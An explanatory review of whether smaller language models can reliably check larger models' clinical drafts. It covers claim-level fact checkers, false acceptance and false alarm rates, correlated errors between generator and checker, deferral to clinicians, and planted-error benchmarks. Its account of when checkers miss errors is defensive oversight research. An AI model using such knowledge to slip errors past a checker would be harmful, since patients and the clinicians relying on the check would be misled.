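# Can a Weaker Model Check a Stronger One? The Evidence from Clinical AI

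## What a checker does in a clinical AI pipeline and what makes it weaker

Large language models are programs that learn to continue a passage by training on huge amounts of text. Hospitals and software vendors now use them to draft clinical documents such as visit notes, discharge summaries and replies to patients. The drafts read well, but they sometimes contain hallucinations, meaning content that neither the patient's record nor medical knowledge supports. The clinician who signs the document is responsible for catching them, but checking a draft closely against a long record uses up much of the time the draft was meant to save. One response is to have a second model check the draft before it reaches the clinician.

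Here, the generator is the model that writes the text, and the checker is the model that judges it without having the right answer. Papers also call the checker a verifier, a critic or a judge, and they call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found 134 healthcare studies of the practice, with 7 from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. Most of the evidence comes from archived cases and benchmarks, and two thirds of the studies used an OpenAI model as the judge. In *Artificial Authority*, another review, Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026) raise the worry that a model capable of writing a flawed recommendation may also approve one. This is a greater concern when the checker is less capable than the generator, as it often is when a pipeline has a limited budget.

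### A discharge summary, claim by claim

A discharge summary tells the next doctor what happened during a hospital stay. Rodrigues and Lopes (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries*, had five models write such summaries from hospital notes. The proprietary models, led by Gemini 1.5 Pro, came closest to the summaries clinicians had written, but hallucinations and missing information remained. A hospital therefore has reason to use a strong model for the draft and to check the result.

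*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker for this kind of text. The system splits the draft into single-fact claims, such as that the patient has a history of chronic lung disease. It splits every note in the patient's record in the same way and stores the resulting facts in a searchable database. For each claim, it retrieves up to 50 of the stored facts closest in meaning and gives them to a language model along with the claim. The model returns a verdict with a short reason. The verdict is "Supported" if the facts support the whole claim, "Not Supported" if they contradict it or support only part of it, and "Not Addressed" if they do not mention it.

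In one example, a draft about a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct yielded 30 claims, of which 27 passed the check. One failed claim was that he was put on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, but the nurses had recorded that the team intubated him for a procedure and took the tube out soon after. The other two were a history of cardiomyopathy and vomiting on arrival, neither of which appeared in the retrieved facts. A clinician who trusts the check has only those three claims to look up.

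*VeriFact* uses the same model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, to write the draft and judge the claims, so its checker is not weaker than its drafter. The pipeline considered here follows the same steps but uses a smaller model as the judge. A large model writes the draft, the small model passes or flags each claim, and a clinician reads the flags, corrects the text and signs it. Some designs don't use a language model for checking at all. For example, *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a layer of logical checks that marks each statement as supported or not.

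A claim-by-claim check misses two kinds of error, however good the model is. It cannot detect what the draft leaves out, and it treats the record as true, so it passes a wrong diagnosis copied from an old note. Omissions are not rare. In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025), twelve physicians graded 840 machine-written medical texts. Missing claims made up 14.0% of the errors they found, and fabricated claims made up 45.7%.

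### Why the smaller model gets the job

Cost is the usual reason for using a weaker checker. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, put a physician's review of one summary at ten minutes and $50. OpenAI's o3-mini did the same review in 22 seconds for 5 cents. Costs add up in a claim-by-claim check because the model runs once per claim, and the median machine-written summary in *VeriFact* contained 28 claims.

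Speed is a less certain reason to use a smaller model. A smaller model needs less computation, but a hospital may run it on slower machines. In the same cost comparison, a 32-billion-parameter model on the hospital's own servers took 25 seconds per summary, while GPT-4o in the cloud took 12.

Protecting patient data may matter more than either. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested only open-weight models, which a hospital can download and run itself, because European data protection law restricts sending patient information to outside commercial servers. Which models a hospital can run depends on its hardware. Aali and colleagues chose open models of 8 billion parameters or fewer for training because these fit on consumer-grade graphics cards. The restriction on using outside servers applies to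 the generator as much as to the checker, and it is not absolute. The health system in the Croxford study, for example, ran GPT-4o and o3-mini on patient notes inside a protected cloud.

### Four meanings of "weaker"

A checker can have fewer parameters than the generator, lower accuracy on the task, less medical training or less information. These often come apart.

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Aali and colleagues had models grade the risk of machine-written texts on a four-level scale. They compared the grades with those of physicians using the F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect match. Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters scored 42.8%, well above Llama 3.1 with 8 billion (25.9%). After training on examples that GPT-4o had produced and graded, the 4-billion model reached 52.7%, above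 Llama with 70 billion parameters (48.0%) and just below GPT-4o (54.5%), neither of which had this extra training.

Medical training helped less than one might expect. In the same test, MedGemma, a medically trained version of Google's Gemma, scored 48.2%, against 45.9% for the general model of the same size. In the German audit by Pakull and colleagues, MedGemma was the worst of six judges at finding errors in letters to cancer patients. With one prompt, it caught 13% of the errors. This result comes from a single medical model working in German, so it shows that medical training doesn't guarantee a good checker, but not that the training does harm.

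The information a checker receives can matter more than its model or instructions. When Chung and colleagues gave their judge 5 retrieved facts per claim, its verdicts matched the clinicians' on 70.9% of claims. With 50 facts per claim and the same model and instructions, they matched on 88.8%.

Here, a checker is weaker if it is less accurate than the generator on the task itself. The capability gap is the difference in how often each solves the task alone. This gap is easy to measure for exam questions, but "solving" is harder to define for a discharge summary, so model size often has to be used as a proxy for ability.

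A small checker with access to the source record may still have the advantage, because its task is narrower than the generator's. One in five patients admitted to hospital arrives with a record about as long as *Moby Dick*, according to Croxford and colleagues. The generator has to find what matters in that record, get the order of events right and compress it into a few hundred words. The checker only has to compare one sentence with a short list of facts. A model that could not write the summary may still be able to detect that the dose in the draft differs from the one in the note, provided that the retrieval step has found the right note.

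### Checking against a source and checking medical reasoning

That advantage depends on having a source. When there is one, the checker's instructions can forbid it to use medical knowledge at all. The checking prompt in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) requires the model to judge each claim only against a summary by the treating clinician. A plausible claim that the summary does not mention counts as "not addressed". The model must also compare certainty, so if the clinician raised pneumonia as a possibility and the text asserts it, the claim counts as contradicted.

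To check medical reasoning, the checker has to know the medicine, because the record doesn't settle whether a drug is safe for a patient with failing kidneys or whether a set of symptoms justifies a scan. One of the six tasks in the study by Aali and colleagues comes close to testing this. The checker saw a patient's short question about a medication and a model's answer, with no document to compare the answer with. The untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 35.7% and GPT-4o scored 59.8%, the widest gap between them on any of the six tasks. When comparing a summary of a chest X-ray report with the findings, they scored about the same (53.0% and 51.9%).

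In an exception to this pattern, the small model also fell far behind on plain-language versions of radiology reports, at 39.0% against 58.7%, although it had the original text. Perhaps judging a paraphrase for lay readers requires knowing what the medical terms imply.

A single claim can require both checking the record and making a medical judgement. One draft in *VeriFact* stated that taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone had led to a patient's confusion. A nurse had noted the swap, but two doctors' notes attributed the confusion to infection. The judge model returned "Not Supported" when the system listed the retrieved facts by relevance, and "Supported" when it listed the same facts by date. The record showed that the patient took the pill but not that the pill caused the confusion, so the model was making a medical judgement about the cause, however its instructions described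 the task.

### False acceptances and false alarms

A checker can be wrong in two ways. Suppose a generator writes ten summaries, four of which contain an error.

| | Checker passes it | Checker flags it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary is wrong | 1 (false acceptance) | 3 | 4 |
| Summary is correct | 4 | 2 (false alarm) | 6 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker passes, here 1 in 4 (25%). The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags, here 2 in 6 (33%). The share of passed summaries that are wrong is a separate measure, which is 1 in 5 here and would change if the generator made more or fewer mistakes.

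It also matters whether a false alarm rate is measured per claim or per summary. Even at a rate of 5% per claim, a correct summary of 28 claims has about a 76% chance of being flagged at least once, if the checker's mistakes are independent.

The original papers do not all use "positive" in the same sense. Aali and colleagues count an unsafe text as a positive, so their "sensitivity" is the share of unsafe texts that the checker catches. Chung and colleagues calculate sensitivity separately for each verdict, so their sensitivity for "Supported" is the share of sound claims that the system passes. A "false positive" is therefore a false alarm in the first case and an accepted error in the second. The text below avoids these terms and converts every result into false acceptances and false alarms where the data allow.

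Converted in this way, the results of Aali and colleagues for sorting texts into safe and unsafe look like this:

| Checker | False acceptance rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters, untrained | 91.4% | 4.0% |
| The same model after training | 8.1% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, untrained | 14.2% | 35.7% |
| The same model after training | 16.1% | 24.8% |
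| GPT-4o, untrained | 16.5% | 13.9% |

The untrained Llama passed nearly everything, so a clinician who saw only its low false alarm rate would have thought it was a good checker. Both versions of Qwen3 let through about as few unsafe texts as GPT-4o did, but they flagged far more safe ones. In this test, then, the main drawback of the better small checkers was extra reading for the clinician, not missed errors. However, the researchers had instructed the generator to put errors of a set severity into most of the test texts, and such errors may be easier to spot than the ones a model makes by itself.

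### Why agreement with clinicians is a different measure

Most studies of judges in healthcare report how closely the judge's verdicts or scores match those of clinicians, and omit both rates. Agreement is often high. Across 13 studies that Li and colleagues compared, raw agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, the judge of patients' questions about surgery agreed with physicians on 93.1% of cases.

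In the best-known study, by Croxford and colleagues, seven physicians scored machine-written summaries of patients' earlier visits on nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and brevity, mostly on five-point scales. The researchers gave language models the same notes, summaries and scoring rules, then compared the models' scores with the physicians' on 40 summaries held back for testing. o3-mini reached an intraclass correlation coefficient of 0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement, but this was not a case of a small model checking a large one. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a more likely candidate for a cheap checker, reached 0.332, and 0.560 after further training.

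Even a coefficient of 0.818 is little guide to how many errors the judge would catch. The study's coefficient is (B − E) / B, where B is the variation between the rated items and E is the variation that remains after accounting for each rater's average, so scoring every item one point too high doesn't lower a judge's result. o3-mini's scores typically equalled the physicians' or exceeded them by a point. The pooled figure also combines accuracy with qualities such as organisation, on which a summary can score well even if it names the wrong drug.

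Clinicians agree least about the claims a checker most needs to catch, those that may be unsupported. In *VeriFact*, they agreed on 88.5% of the claims from machine-written drafts, but on only 34.0% of those that at least one of them had marked "Not Supported". Part of that drop is automatic, since one dissenting vote puts a claim in the group, but the low agreement still leaves a weak standard for deciding what counts as an error. Genovese and colleagues reviewed studies of patient-facing answers and likewise found that judges were strong on grammar and scientific consensus but much weaker on missing content and possible harm.

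Pakull and colleagues measured agreement and error detection on the same letters to cancer patients. Chance-corrected agreement with the experts was high for most judges, with a median of about 0.84, but the share of errors caught ranged from 13% to 90%. The judge that caught 90% had the lowest agreement, 0.517, because it also raised many false alarms. When errors are rare, agreement comes mostly from passing text without errors. For example, if 5 letters in 100 contain an error, a checker that passes all 100 agrees with the experts on 95 of them but catches none of the errors.

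## What theory says a second check can add

How far a clinician should trust a draft that has passed a check depends on how often the generator is wrong and whether the two models tend to get the same things wrong, as well as on the checker's false acceptance and false alarm rates.

### Errors among the accepted answers

Let e be the generator's error rate, f the checker's false acceptance rate and g its false alarm rate. A share e × f of all answers is wrong and accepted, and a share (1 − e) × (1 − g) is correct and accepted. The error rate among accepted answers is therefore

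ef / (ef + (1 − e)(1 − g)).

Suppose a generator answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, an error rate of 10%. A checker with a 10% false alarm rate flags 90 of the 900 correct answers and accepts the other 810. If it also accepts 71% of the wrong answers, a figure from the measurements of shared errors discussed later, 71 errors remain among 881 accepted answers, or 8.1%. The check has then barely helped, even though it accepts 90% of correct answers. If it accepts only 20% of the wrong answers, 20 errors remain among 830 accepted answers, or 2.4%.

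*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls this improvement "verifier gain", defined as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's accuracy. It is 1.9 percentage points for the first checker and 7.6 for the second. The paper tests the measure on 144 pairings of models, in which the generator kept answering until the checker accepted an answer or ten attempts had passed. The calculated gain predicted the actual improvement well.

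Whether checking helps can depend on those retries. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the success rate of such a system as the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, multiplied by the share of accepted answers that are correct. With a single attempt per question, the second checker gives 83.0% × 97.6%, or 81%. This is lower than the 90% the generator achieved unchecked, because the checker rejects 90 correct answers and there are no retries to replace them.

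In a clinical pipeline, a flagged draft usually goes to a person, so the benefit depends on what that person does with it. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2026) accounts for this with a repair probability. If clinicians correct three quarters of the 80 errors that the second checker flags, they remove 60 of the original 100 errors and leave 40 in the 1,000 answers. The formula assumes that corrections never introduce new errors.

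### A better generator and the same checker

Now let the generator improve until only 20 of its 1,000 answers are wrong, and keep both checkers as they were.

| Wrong answers in 1,000 | False acceptance rate | Errors accepted | Error rate among accepted | True alarms | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% | 71 | 8.1% | 29 | 90 | 24% |
| 100 | 20% | 20 | 2.4% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
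| 20 | 71% | 14 | 1.6% | 6 | 98 | 6% |
| 20 | 20% | 4 | 0.5% | 16 | 98 | 14% |

The accepted answers are now safer, but a flag is much less likely to mark a real error, because there are far fewer wrong answers to catch and slightly more correct ones to flag by mistake. A clinician who looks up every flag from the first checker used to find an error about one time in four and now finds one about one time in eighteen. For its flags to be right as often as before, the checker would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10% to below 2%.

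The share of answers that pass is a poor measure of any of this. For the first checker, it rises only from 88.1% to 89.6%, although four fifths of the errors have gone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both of the judge's rates on a set of human-labelled cases, then using those rates to correct the raw pass rate.

The table assumes that the checker's rates stay the same when the generator changes, which may be wrong. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) analyses the same problem in systems where a primary program does the work and a checker looks for its failures. It shows that the share of failures a checker catches cannot be defined without specifying the primary, because the primary determines which outputs the checker sees. A better primary can therefore leave more failures undetected. The paper's example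 is a repair that removes a bug the checker would have caught and introduces one that it misses. Similarly, a new generator might make 50 errors instead of 100, but the checker might miss 30 instead of 20. Tests on real output are needed to find out whether stronger language models do make errors that are harder to catch.

Popov and Strigini give a related warning about tests that use deliberately inserted faults. Such tests work for computer faults caused by cosmic rays, because stronger radiation in the laboratory produces the same mix of faults as normal use, only more often. For design faults, nobody knows whether the inserted ones resemble the real ones. In principle, the catch rate in real use could be anything from 0 to 100%, although they consider the extremes unlikely. An error that a researcher plants in a medical note is closer to an inserted design fault than to one caused by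 radiation.

### When both models fail on the same cases

Suppose the generator is wrong on a share e of questions and the checker, answering alone, is wrong on a share c. If r is the correlation between their errors, the share of questions on which both are wrong is

P(both wrong) = ec + r√(e(1 − e)c(1 − c)).

The first term is what independence would give, and the second is the extra overlap. Take e = 0.1 and c = 0.2, so that the checker is the weaker model by ten percentage points. With r = 0, both are wrong on 2% of questions, which is 20% of the generator's errors. With r = 0.5, both are wrong on 8%, which is 80% of them. If the checker misses an error exactly when it would have erred itself, these are its false acceptance rates, and the other results for 1,000 questions follow:

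| Correlation r | Generator's errors missed | False alarms | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 2.7% |
| 0.25 | 50 of 100 | 150 of 900 | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | 80 of 100 | 120 of 900 | 9.3% |

Both models have the same accuracy in every row. In the last row the check is almost worthless, because it leaves the error rate close to the original 10%. Yet this checker raises the fewest false alarms, so it would seem the least troublesome to use. Independence can also matter more than ability. A checker as accurate as the generator (c = 0.1), with r = 0.5, misses 55% of the errors, while the weaker but independent one misses 20%. However, the more accurate checker raises false alarms on only 5% of correct answers, compared with 20% for the weaker one.

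The assumption that a checker misses an error exactly when it errs itself is safe only for yes/no questions, which have only one wrong answer. On an exam question with five options, the checker may choose a different wrong answer from the generator's and so flag the error, in which case the formula overstates the misses. The formula understates them if a fluent explanation persuades a checker that would have answered correctly alone. It also requires e and c to be measured on the same set of questions. With these two error rates, r cannot exceed 0.67, at which point the checker misses every error.

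Two models' errors can overlap even if neither model influenced the other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) gave the original theory for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Some inputs are harder than others, and the programs tend to fail together on the hard ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 questions are hard. The generator is wrong on 40% of the hard questions and 2.5% of the rest, and the checker on 60% and 10%. These figures again give overall error rates of 10% and 20%. The two models fail independently on each question, but 80 of the generator's 100 errors are on hard questions. The checker misses 48 of those 80 and 2 of the other 20, which is half of all the generator's errors and corresponds to r = 0.25.

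Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) applied this reasoning to medicine early on. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, they modelled software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays for a human reader. The chance that the software and the reader both miss a cancer is the product of their separate miss rates plus a covariance term, which they did not expect to be zero. They also pointed out that software especially good at finding the cancers readers find hardest could be very useful even if it were much worse on most others. Likewise, a small language model that is weak overall could be very useful if it does well on the cases the generator handles poorly.

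Running the same checker again does not solve the problem either. An error that has passed once is more likely than average to be one the checker cannot detect, so the errors left for a second pass are harder to catch. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates the effect for a checker that accepts 30% of wrong answers on average and never rejects a correct one, when half of the answers are wrong. After five passes, 0.2% of the accepted answers would be wrong if the verdicts were independent, but 4.7% would be wrong if any two verdicts on the same error had a correlation of 0.3. These figures come from a mathematical model that represents everything the passes have in common as a single number for each error.

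If the checker always accepts certain errors, repeating the check cannot remove them. In the example of 100 wrong answers, if it always accepts half of them, 50 would survive any number of passes and make up at least 5.3% of the answers it accepts. Extra passes can also do harm, because each one rejects some correct answers, and Han shows that these losses can eventually outweigh the benefit of removing more errors. Han and Gutiérrez both conclude that money is better spent on a different kind of check, such as another model family or a new source of evidence, than on repeating the same one.

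### Is checking easier than answering?

The case for a weaker checker rests largely on the idea that recognising a right answer takes less ability than finding one. For example, checking the rows, columns and boxes of a completed Sudoku is routine, but filling them in requires a search. A calculation with its steps written out is also easier to check than to produce, as is a statement that cites the line of the record it came from.

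Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one, however. According to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), it is easier in a formal sense when a question has exactly one correct answer. Anyone who can answer the question can check a proposed answer by comparing it with their own, whereas someone who can only check might have to try an enormous number of candidates to find the answer. (The proof that answering is harder depends on P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than to check.) When many answers are correct, checking can be harder than answering. For example, it is easy to draw two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of links, but it can be hard to tell whether somebody else's two networks differ. Clinical writing is somewhat similar. A patient's message has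 many acceptable replies, and a model may be able to write a safe, conventional one without being able to judge an unusual one.

Knowledge questions offer no such shortcut. Lu and colleagues compared nine kinds of task and found that checking helped more in school mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than in tests of science, social science and common knowledge. They argue that a checker needs essentially the same knowledge as a solver in the second group. Medical reasoning probably belongs there too, although none of the nine tasks was clinical.

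Gutiérrez takes a limit on any yes/no check from a statistical result known as Le Cam's method. The limit depends on D, the total variation distance between the correct drafts and the wrong drafts as the checker sees them. D is 0 if every kind of draft is equally common in both groups, and 1 if the groups have nothing in common. The false acceptance rate and the false alarm rate must add up to at least 1 − D. If D is 0.6, for example, a checker with a 10% false alarm rate must accept at least 30% of the wrong drafts.

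The phrase "as the checker sees them" is the key one for a clinical pipeline. The sentence "she takes 5 mg of warfarin a day" is true of one patient and false of another, and no reader could tell which without the record. Adding the right page of the record separates the two cases completely, so D rises to 1 and the limit disappears. Missing expertise has a similar effect. If a safe and an unsafe treatment plan look alike to a model that does not know the medicine, D is small for that model, even if the difference is obvious to a specialist. The bound is only an upper limit on how well a check can do, and a checker may fall well short of it. The bound also does not prove that writing is harder than checking.

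A weak model may have an advantage in recognizing a correct answer, a task that falls between looking it up and working it out. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, and at some stages they were well above chance at confirming facts while scoring near zero at producing them. GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap on real basketball scores from around 2013. It could give the right score only half of the time, but when shown a score to check, it rejected 20% of the correct ones (false alarms) and accepted 12% of the altered ones (false acceptances). The researchers altered the scores themselves, so the 12% rate may not hold for mistakes that another model makes.

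Other results in the same study count against small checkers. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one. A checker that did this would approve a dose that a guideline has since withdrawn. In commercial model families, the smaller versions kept more of the larger models' ability to accept true statements than of their ability to reject false ones. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the study, declined to answer most questions on thinly documented subjects but still judged other people's answers to them. A pipeline that relies on the checker to decline when it doesn't know the answer could therefore receive a confident "correct" on a question the same model would have declined to answer.

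### Accept, reject or defer

A cheap checker can leave some cases to a more expensive check, such as inspection by a person. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which the cheap checker gives each output a score between 0 and 1. The system accepts outputs that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to the expensive check.

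They prove that this is the best possible policy based on the score alone if the score is calibrated, meaning that 80% of outputs scoring 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other score. The thresholds then follow from how harmful each mistake is relative to the burden of a clinician's review. Suppose a review counts as a loss of 1, accepting a wrong draft as 50 and discarding a correct one as 5. For a draft with score W, the expected loss is 50 × (1 − W) for accepting it, 5 × W for rejecting it and 1 for sending it to the clinician. Accepting has the lowest expected loss when W is above 0.98, and rejecting does when W is below 0.2. All other drafts go to the clinician, including one that is 97% likely to be correct.

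Calibration alone does not make a checker useful. If 90% of drafts are correct, a checker that gives every draft a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the clinician tell which drafts are wrong. Under the assumptions above, every draft would go to the clinician. If an accepted error were only as bad as 5 reviews, the system would accept every draft. Kiyani and colleagues call the missing property sharpness, meaning that scores often lie close to 0 or 1. A small model that is unsure about most medical claims might be well calibrated and still save the clinician hardly any time.

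Few models are calibrated, so the paper also gives a procedure that doesn't assume calibration. It starts with two thresholds and adjusts them whenever the expensive check reveals a mistake or confirms a decision, to keep both error rates near chosen targets. It must also send a small random sample of the accepted and rejected outputs to the expensive check, because otherwise the system could start accepting errors without anyone noticing. In a hospital, clinicians would therefore review some drafts in full even though the checker had passed them.

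On small Sudoku puzzles, using the strong check at every step solved 44.2% of puzzles with 5.32 strong checks per puzzle, while the weak checker alone solved 33.6%. The combined policy solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the weak checker's scores were less decisive, the combined policy saved fewer strong checks and lost more accuracy. It reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 when the strong check was always used.

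The theory treats the expensive check as the truth, which is reasonable for Sudoku because a puzzle has a definite solution. A clinician's reading is less reliable, as the disagreements over unsupported claims in *VeriFact* showed. In a hospital, the procedure would control how often the system disagrees with the clinician, including when the clinician is wrong. The targets are also averages over all cases. A system could hold false acceptances at 5% overall while accepting a much larger share of the errors in notes about children or rare diseases, if such notes were a small part of the total.

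## Tests with errors planted in medical text

In a planted-error test, researchers take a text they know to be correct, change one thing in it, such as the diagnosis, and ask a model whether the text contains an error. Because they made the errors themselves, they know which texts are wrong. They also include unaltered texts, so the test gives both a false acceptance rate and a false alarm rate. These tests show how well small and large models find the same errors, but they cannot show how well a model checks a stronger model's output, because they have no generator in the usual sense.

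### Wrong diagnoses in clinical notes

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first public test of this kind for clinical notes, with 3,848 short texts. Most come from medical exam questions. Annotators wrote the right answer into the patient's story to make a correct note, and a wrong answer to make a faulty one. In one example, a young man collapses while pitching in a baseball game. The examination points to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, but the faulty note gives the diagnosis as aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. The other 488 texts are real notes from University of Washington hospitals. Medical students added errors to half of them, and each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

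About half of the 925 test texts contain an error, so flagging every text would give an accuracy of 51%. Phi-3, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 52.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of the models at 70.2%. Two doctors who read 569 of the texts scored 79.6% and 71.6%, one well above the best model and the other close to it.

*A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) gave the same test to nine models, including GPT-5. For each text, the researchers searched the training set for the ten most similar examples and put these in the prompt. With these examples, GPT-5 scored 74.1%, between the two doctors' scores. The doctors are an uncertain standard, however, because on the 242 texts they both read, they agreed only 69.0% of the time on whether there was an error.

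Accuracy is a poor guide to how these models would behave as checkers. The two error rates below can be calculated from each model's accuracy and the share of errors it caught.

| Model | Accuracy | False acceptance rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 37.5% | 21.8% |
| o1-preview | 67.5% | 4.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4.1, with ten similar examples | 72.9% | 32.8% | 21.1% |
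| GPT-5, with ten similar examples | 74.1% | 5.1% | 48.0% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 differ in accuracy by about one point, but GPT-4.1 misses a third of the errors and GPT-5 flags almost half of the correct notes. If 20 of 1,000 notes contained an error, GPT-5 would catch 19 of them at these rates, but would also flag 470 correct notes. A clinician could trust the notes GPT-5 didn't flag, but would have to reread about half of the total, and only one in 26 flagged notes would contain an error. With ten random examples instead of similar ones, GPT-5's false alarm rate was higher, at 55%.

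Some smaller models scored not much lower. With the same prompting, OpenAI's o1-mini reached 72.3% and o4-mini 70.8%, although GPT-4.1 mini (65.1%) and GPT-4o mini (61.8%) did clearly worse. The o-series models reason at length before answering, which may matter more here than size.

Some models may have been trained on the exam questions. o1-preview scored 72.9% on the exam-based notes but only 57.6% on the private hospital notes, and Ben Abacha and colleagues suggest familiarity with public texts as a reason. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the hospital notes (75.0%) than on the exam-based ones (67.5%).

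### Errors close to the truth

False answers vary in how closely they resemble the correct one. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this variation in *MedHallu*, using 10,000 questions drawn from medical research papers. They gave each question and its correct answer to Qwen2.5, a 14-billion-parameter model, which wrote a false answer that resembled the correct one. Three other modest-sized models then tried to pick the more accurate of the two answers. They called a false answer hard if it fooled all three models and easy if it fooled only one.

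The study reports F1 scores for finding the false answers. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where R is the share of errors that a checker catches and P is the share of its flags that are right. GPT-4o scored highest, with 0.844 on easy answers and 0.625 on hard ones. For the three models used to sort the answers, part of such a drop would come from the sorting itself, because answers counted as hard only if they had fooled those models. GPT-4o was not one of the three, although its smaller relative GPT-4o mini was. GPT-4o's drop therefore suggests that errors which fool some models tend to fool others too.

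To find out what made errors hard to detect, the researchers generated 50 false answers for each question and grouped them by meaning. The groups that fooled the models were only slightly closer to the true answer, with an average similarity of 0.715 against 0.696 for the other groups. The type of error made a clearer difference. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters caught 54% of the answers that left out essential information and 77% of those that invented evidence. However, only about 50 answers, or 0.5% of the test, contained invented evidence.

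Giving a checker the passage behind the question helped more than using a larger model. Without the passage, GPT-4o mini scored 0.607 and GPT-4o scored 0.737. With it, they scored 0.841 and 0.877. The scores imply that GPT-4o mini caught about half of the false answers without the passage and 86% with it. This supports the idea that a small checker can do well when it has a source to compare the text with. But the benefit was much smaller for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which went from 0.606 to 0.676.

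Pandit and colleagues also let the checkers answer "not sure", a simple way of deferring to someone else. GPT-4o gave a definite verdict on only 34% of the answers, and its F1 on those rose to 0.795. GPT-4o mini gave a verdict on 98%, so a pipeline that relied on it to refer difficult cases to a clinician would refer very few. But another small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, gave a verdict on only 38%.

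According to the study, a model's size is not necessarily linked to its ability to detect errors. One reason it gives is that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 0.606 without the passage, while the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 0.515. But only 49.5% of Qwen's flags were right. If true and false answers were equally common in the test, Qwen flagged 78% of the false answers and 80% of the true ones, which is no better than guessing, while Gemma flagged 40% of the false answers and 14% of the true ones. Gemma missed more errors but was better at telling false answers from true ones.

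### Two versions of the same note

In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) found the same problem across many models. In tests like MEDEC, most faulty notes have a correct version that differs by a single sentence. A checker that recognises the error should flag the faulty note and pass the correct one. The Both-Correct Rate (BCR) is the share of pairs on which it does both. The checker judges each note separately, and the researchers pair the verdicts afterwards. A checker that tossed a coin for each note would have an expected BCR of 25% (0.5 × 0.5).

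The study tested 15 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, five of which had medical training. The 680 pairs came from four test sets: the exam-based part of MEDEC, the English and Chinese sets from the MedErrBench benchmark, and the Japanese set MedRECT. Each model judged every set four times, once for each combination of prompt (neutral or cautious) and output setting (with or without randomness). The models received no examples or extra training.

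Thirteen of the 15 models had an average BCR below 25%. The best, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, reached 28.0%, and UltraMedical with 70 billion reached 25.7%. The researchers also ran one commercial model, GPT-5 mini, on the MEDEC notes. It reached 42.3%, while the best open model on those notes reached 24.3%.

The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 came last, with 4.6%. On average, it caught 94.2% of the errors (its sensitivity) but passed only 7.2% of the correct notes (its specificity). The table shows how three models would do on 100 faulty and 100 correct notes at their average rates, alongside a checker that flags everything.

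| Checker | Faulty notes flagged | Correct notes flagged | F1 | BCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every note | 100 | 100 | 0.67 | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 94 | 93 | 0.66 | 4.6% |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 69 | 49 | 0.64 | 28.0% |
| UltraMedical, 70 billion | 47 | 27 | 0.54 | 25.7% |

F1 ranks these checkers in almost the reverse of the order a hospital would want. It doesn't count the correct notes a checker passes, so when half of the notes are faulty, a checker can score 0.67 by flagging every note. On the MEDEC notes, Gemma's average F1 was 0.68 and GPT-5 mini's was 0.66, but Gemma's BCR was 5.5% and GPT-5 mini's was 42.3%.

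Although Gemma's false acceptance rate is only 5.8%, the notes it passes are hardly safer than the rest. In a hospital where 100 of 1,000 notes contain an error, Gemma would flag 929 notes and pass 71. About 6 of those 71 would contain an error, or 8.2%, compared with 10% of all notes before the check.

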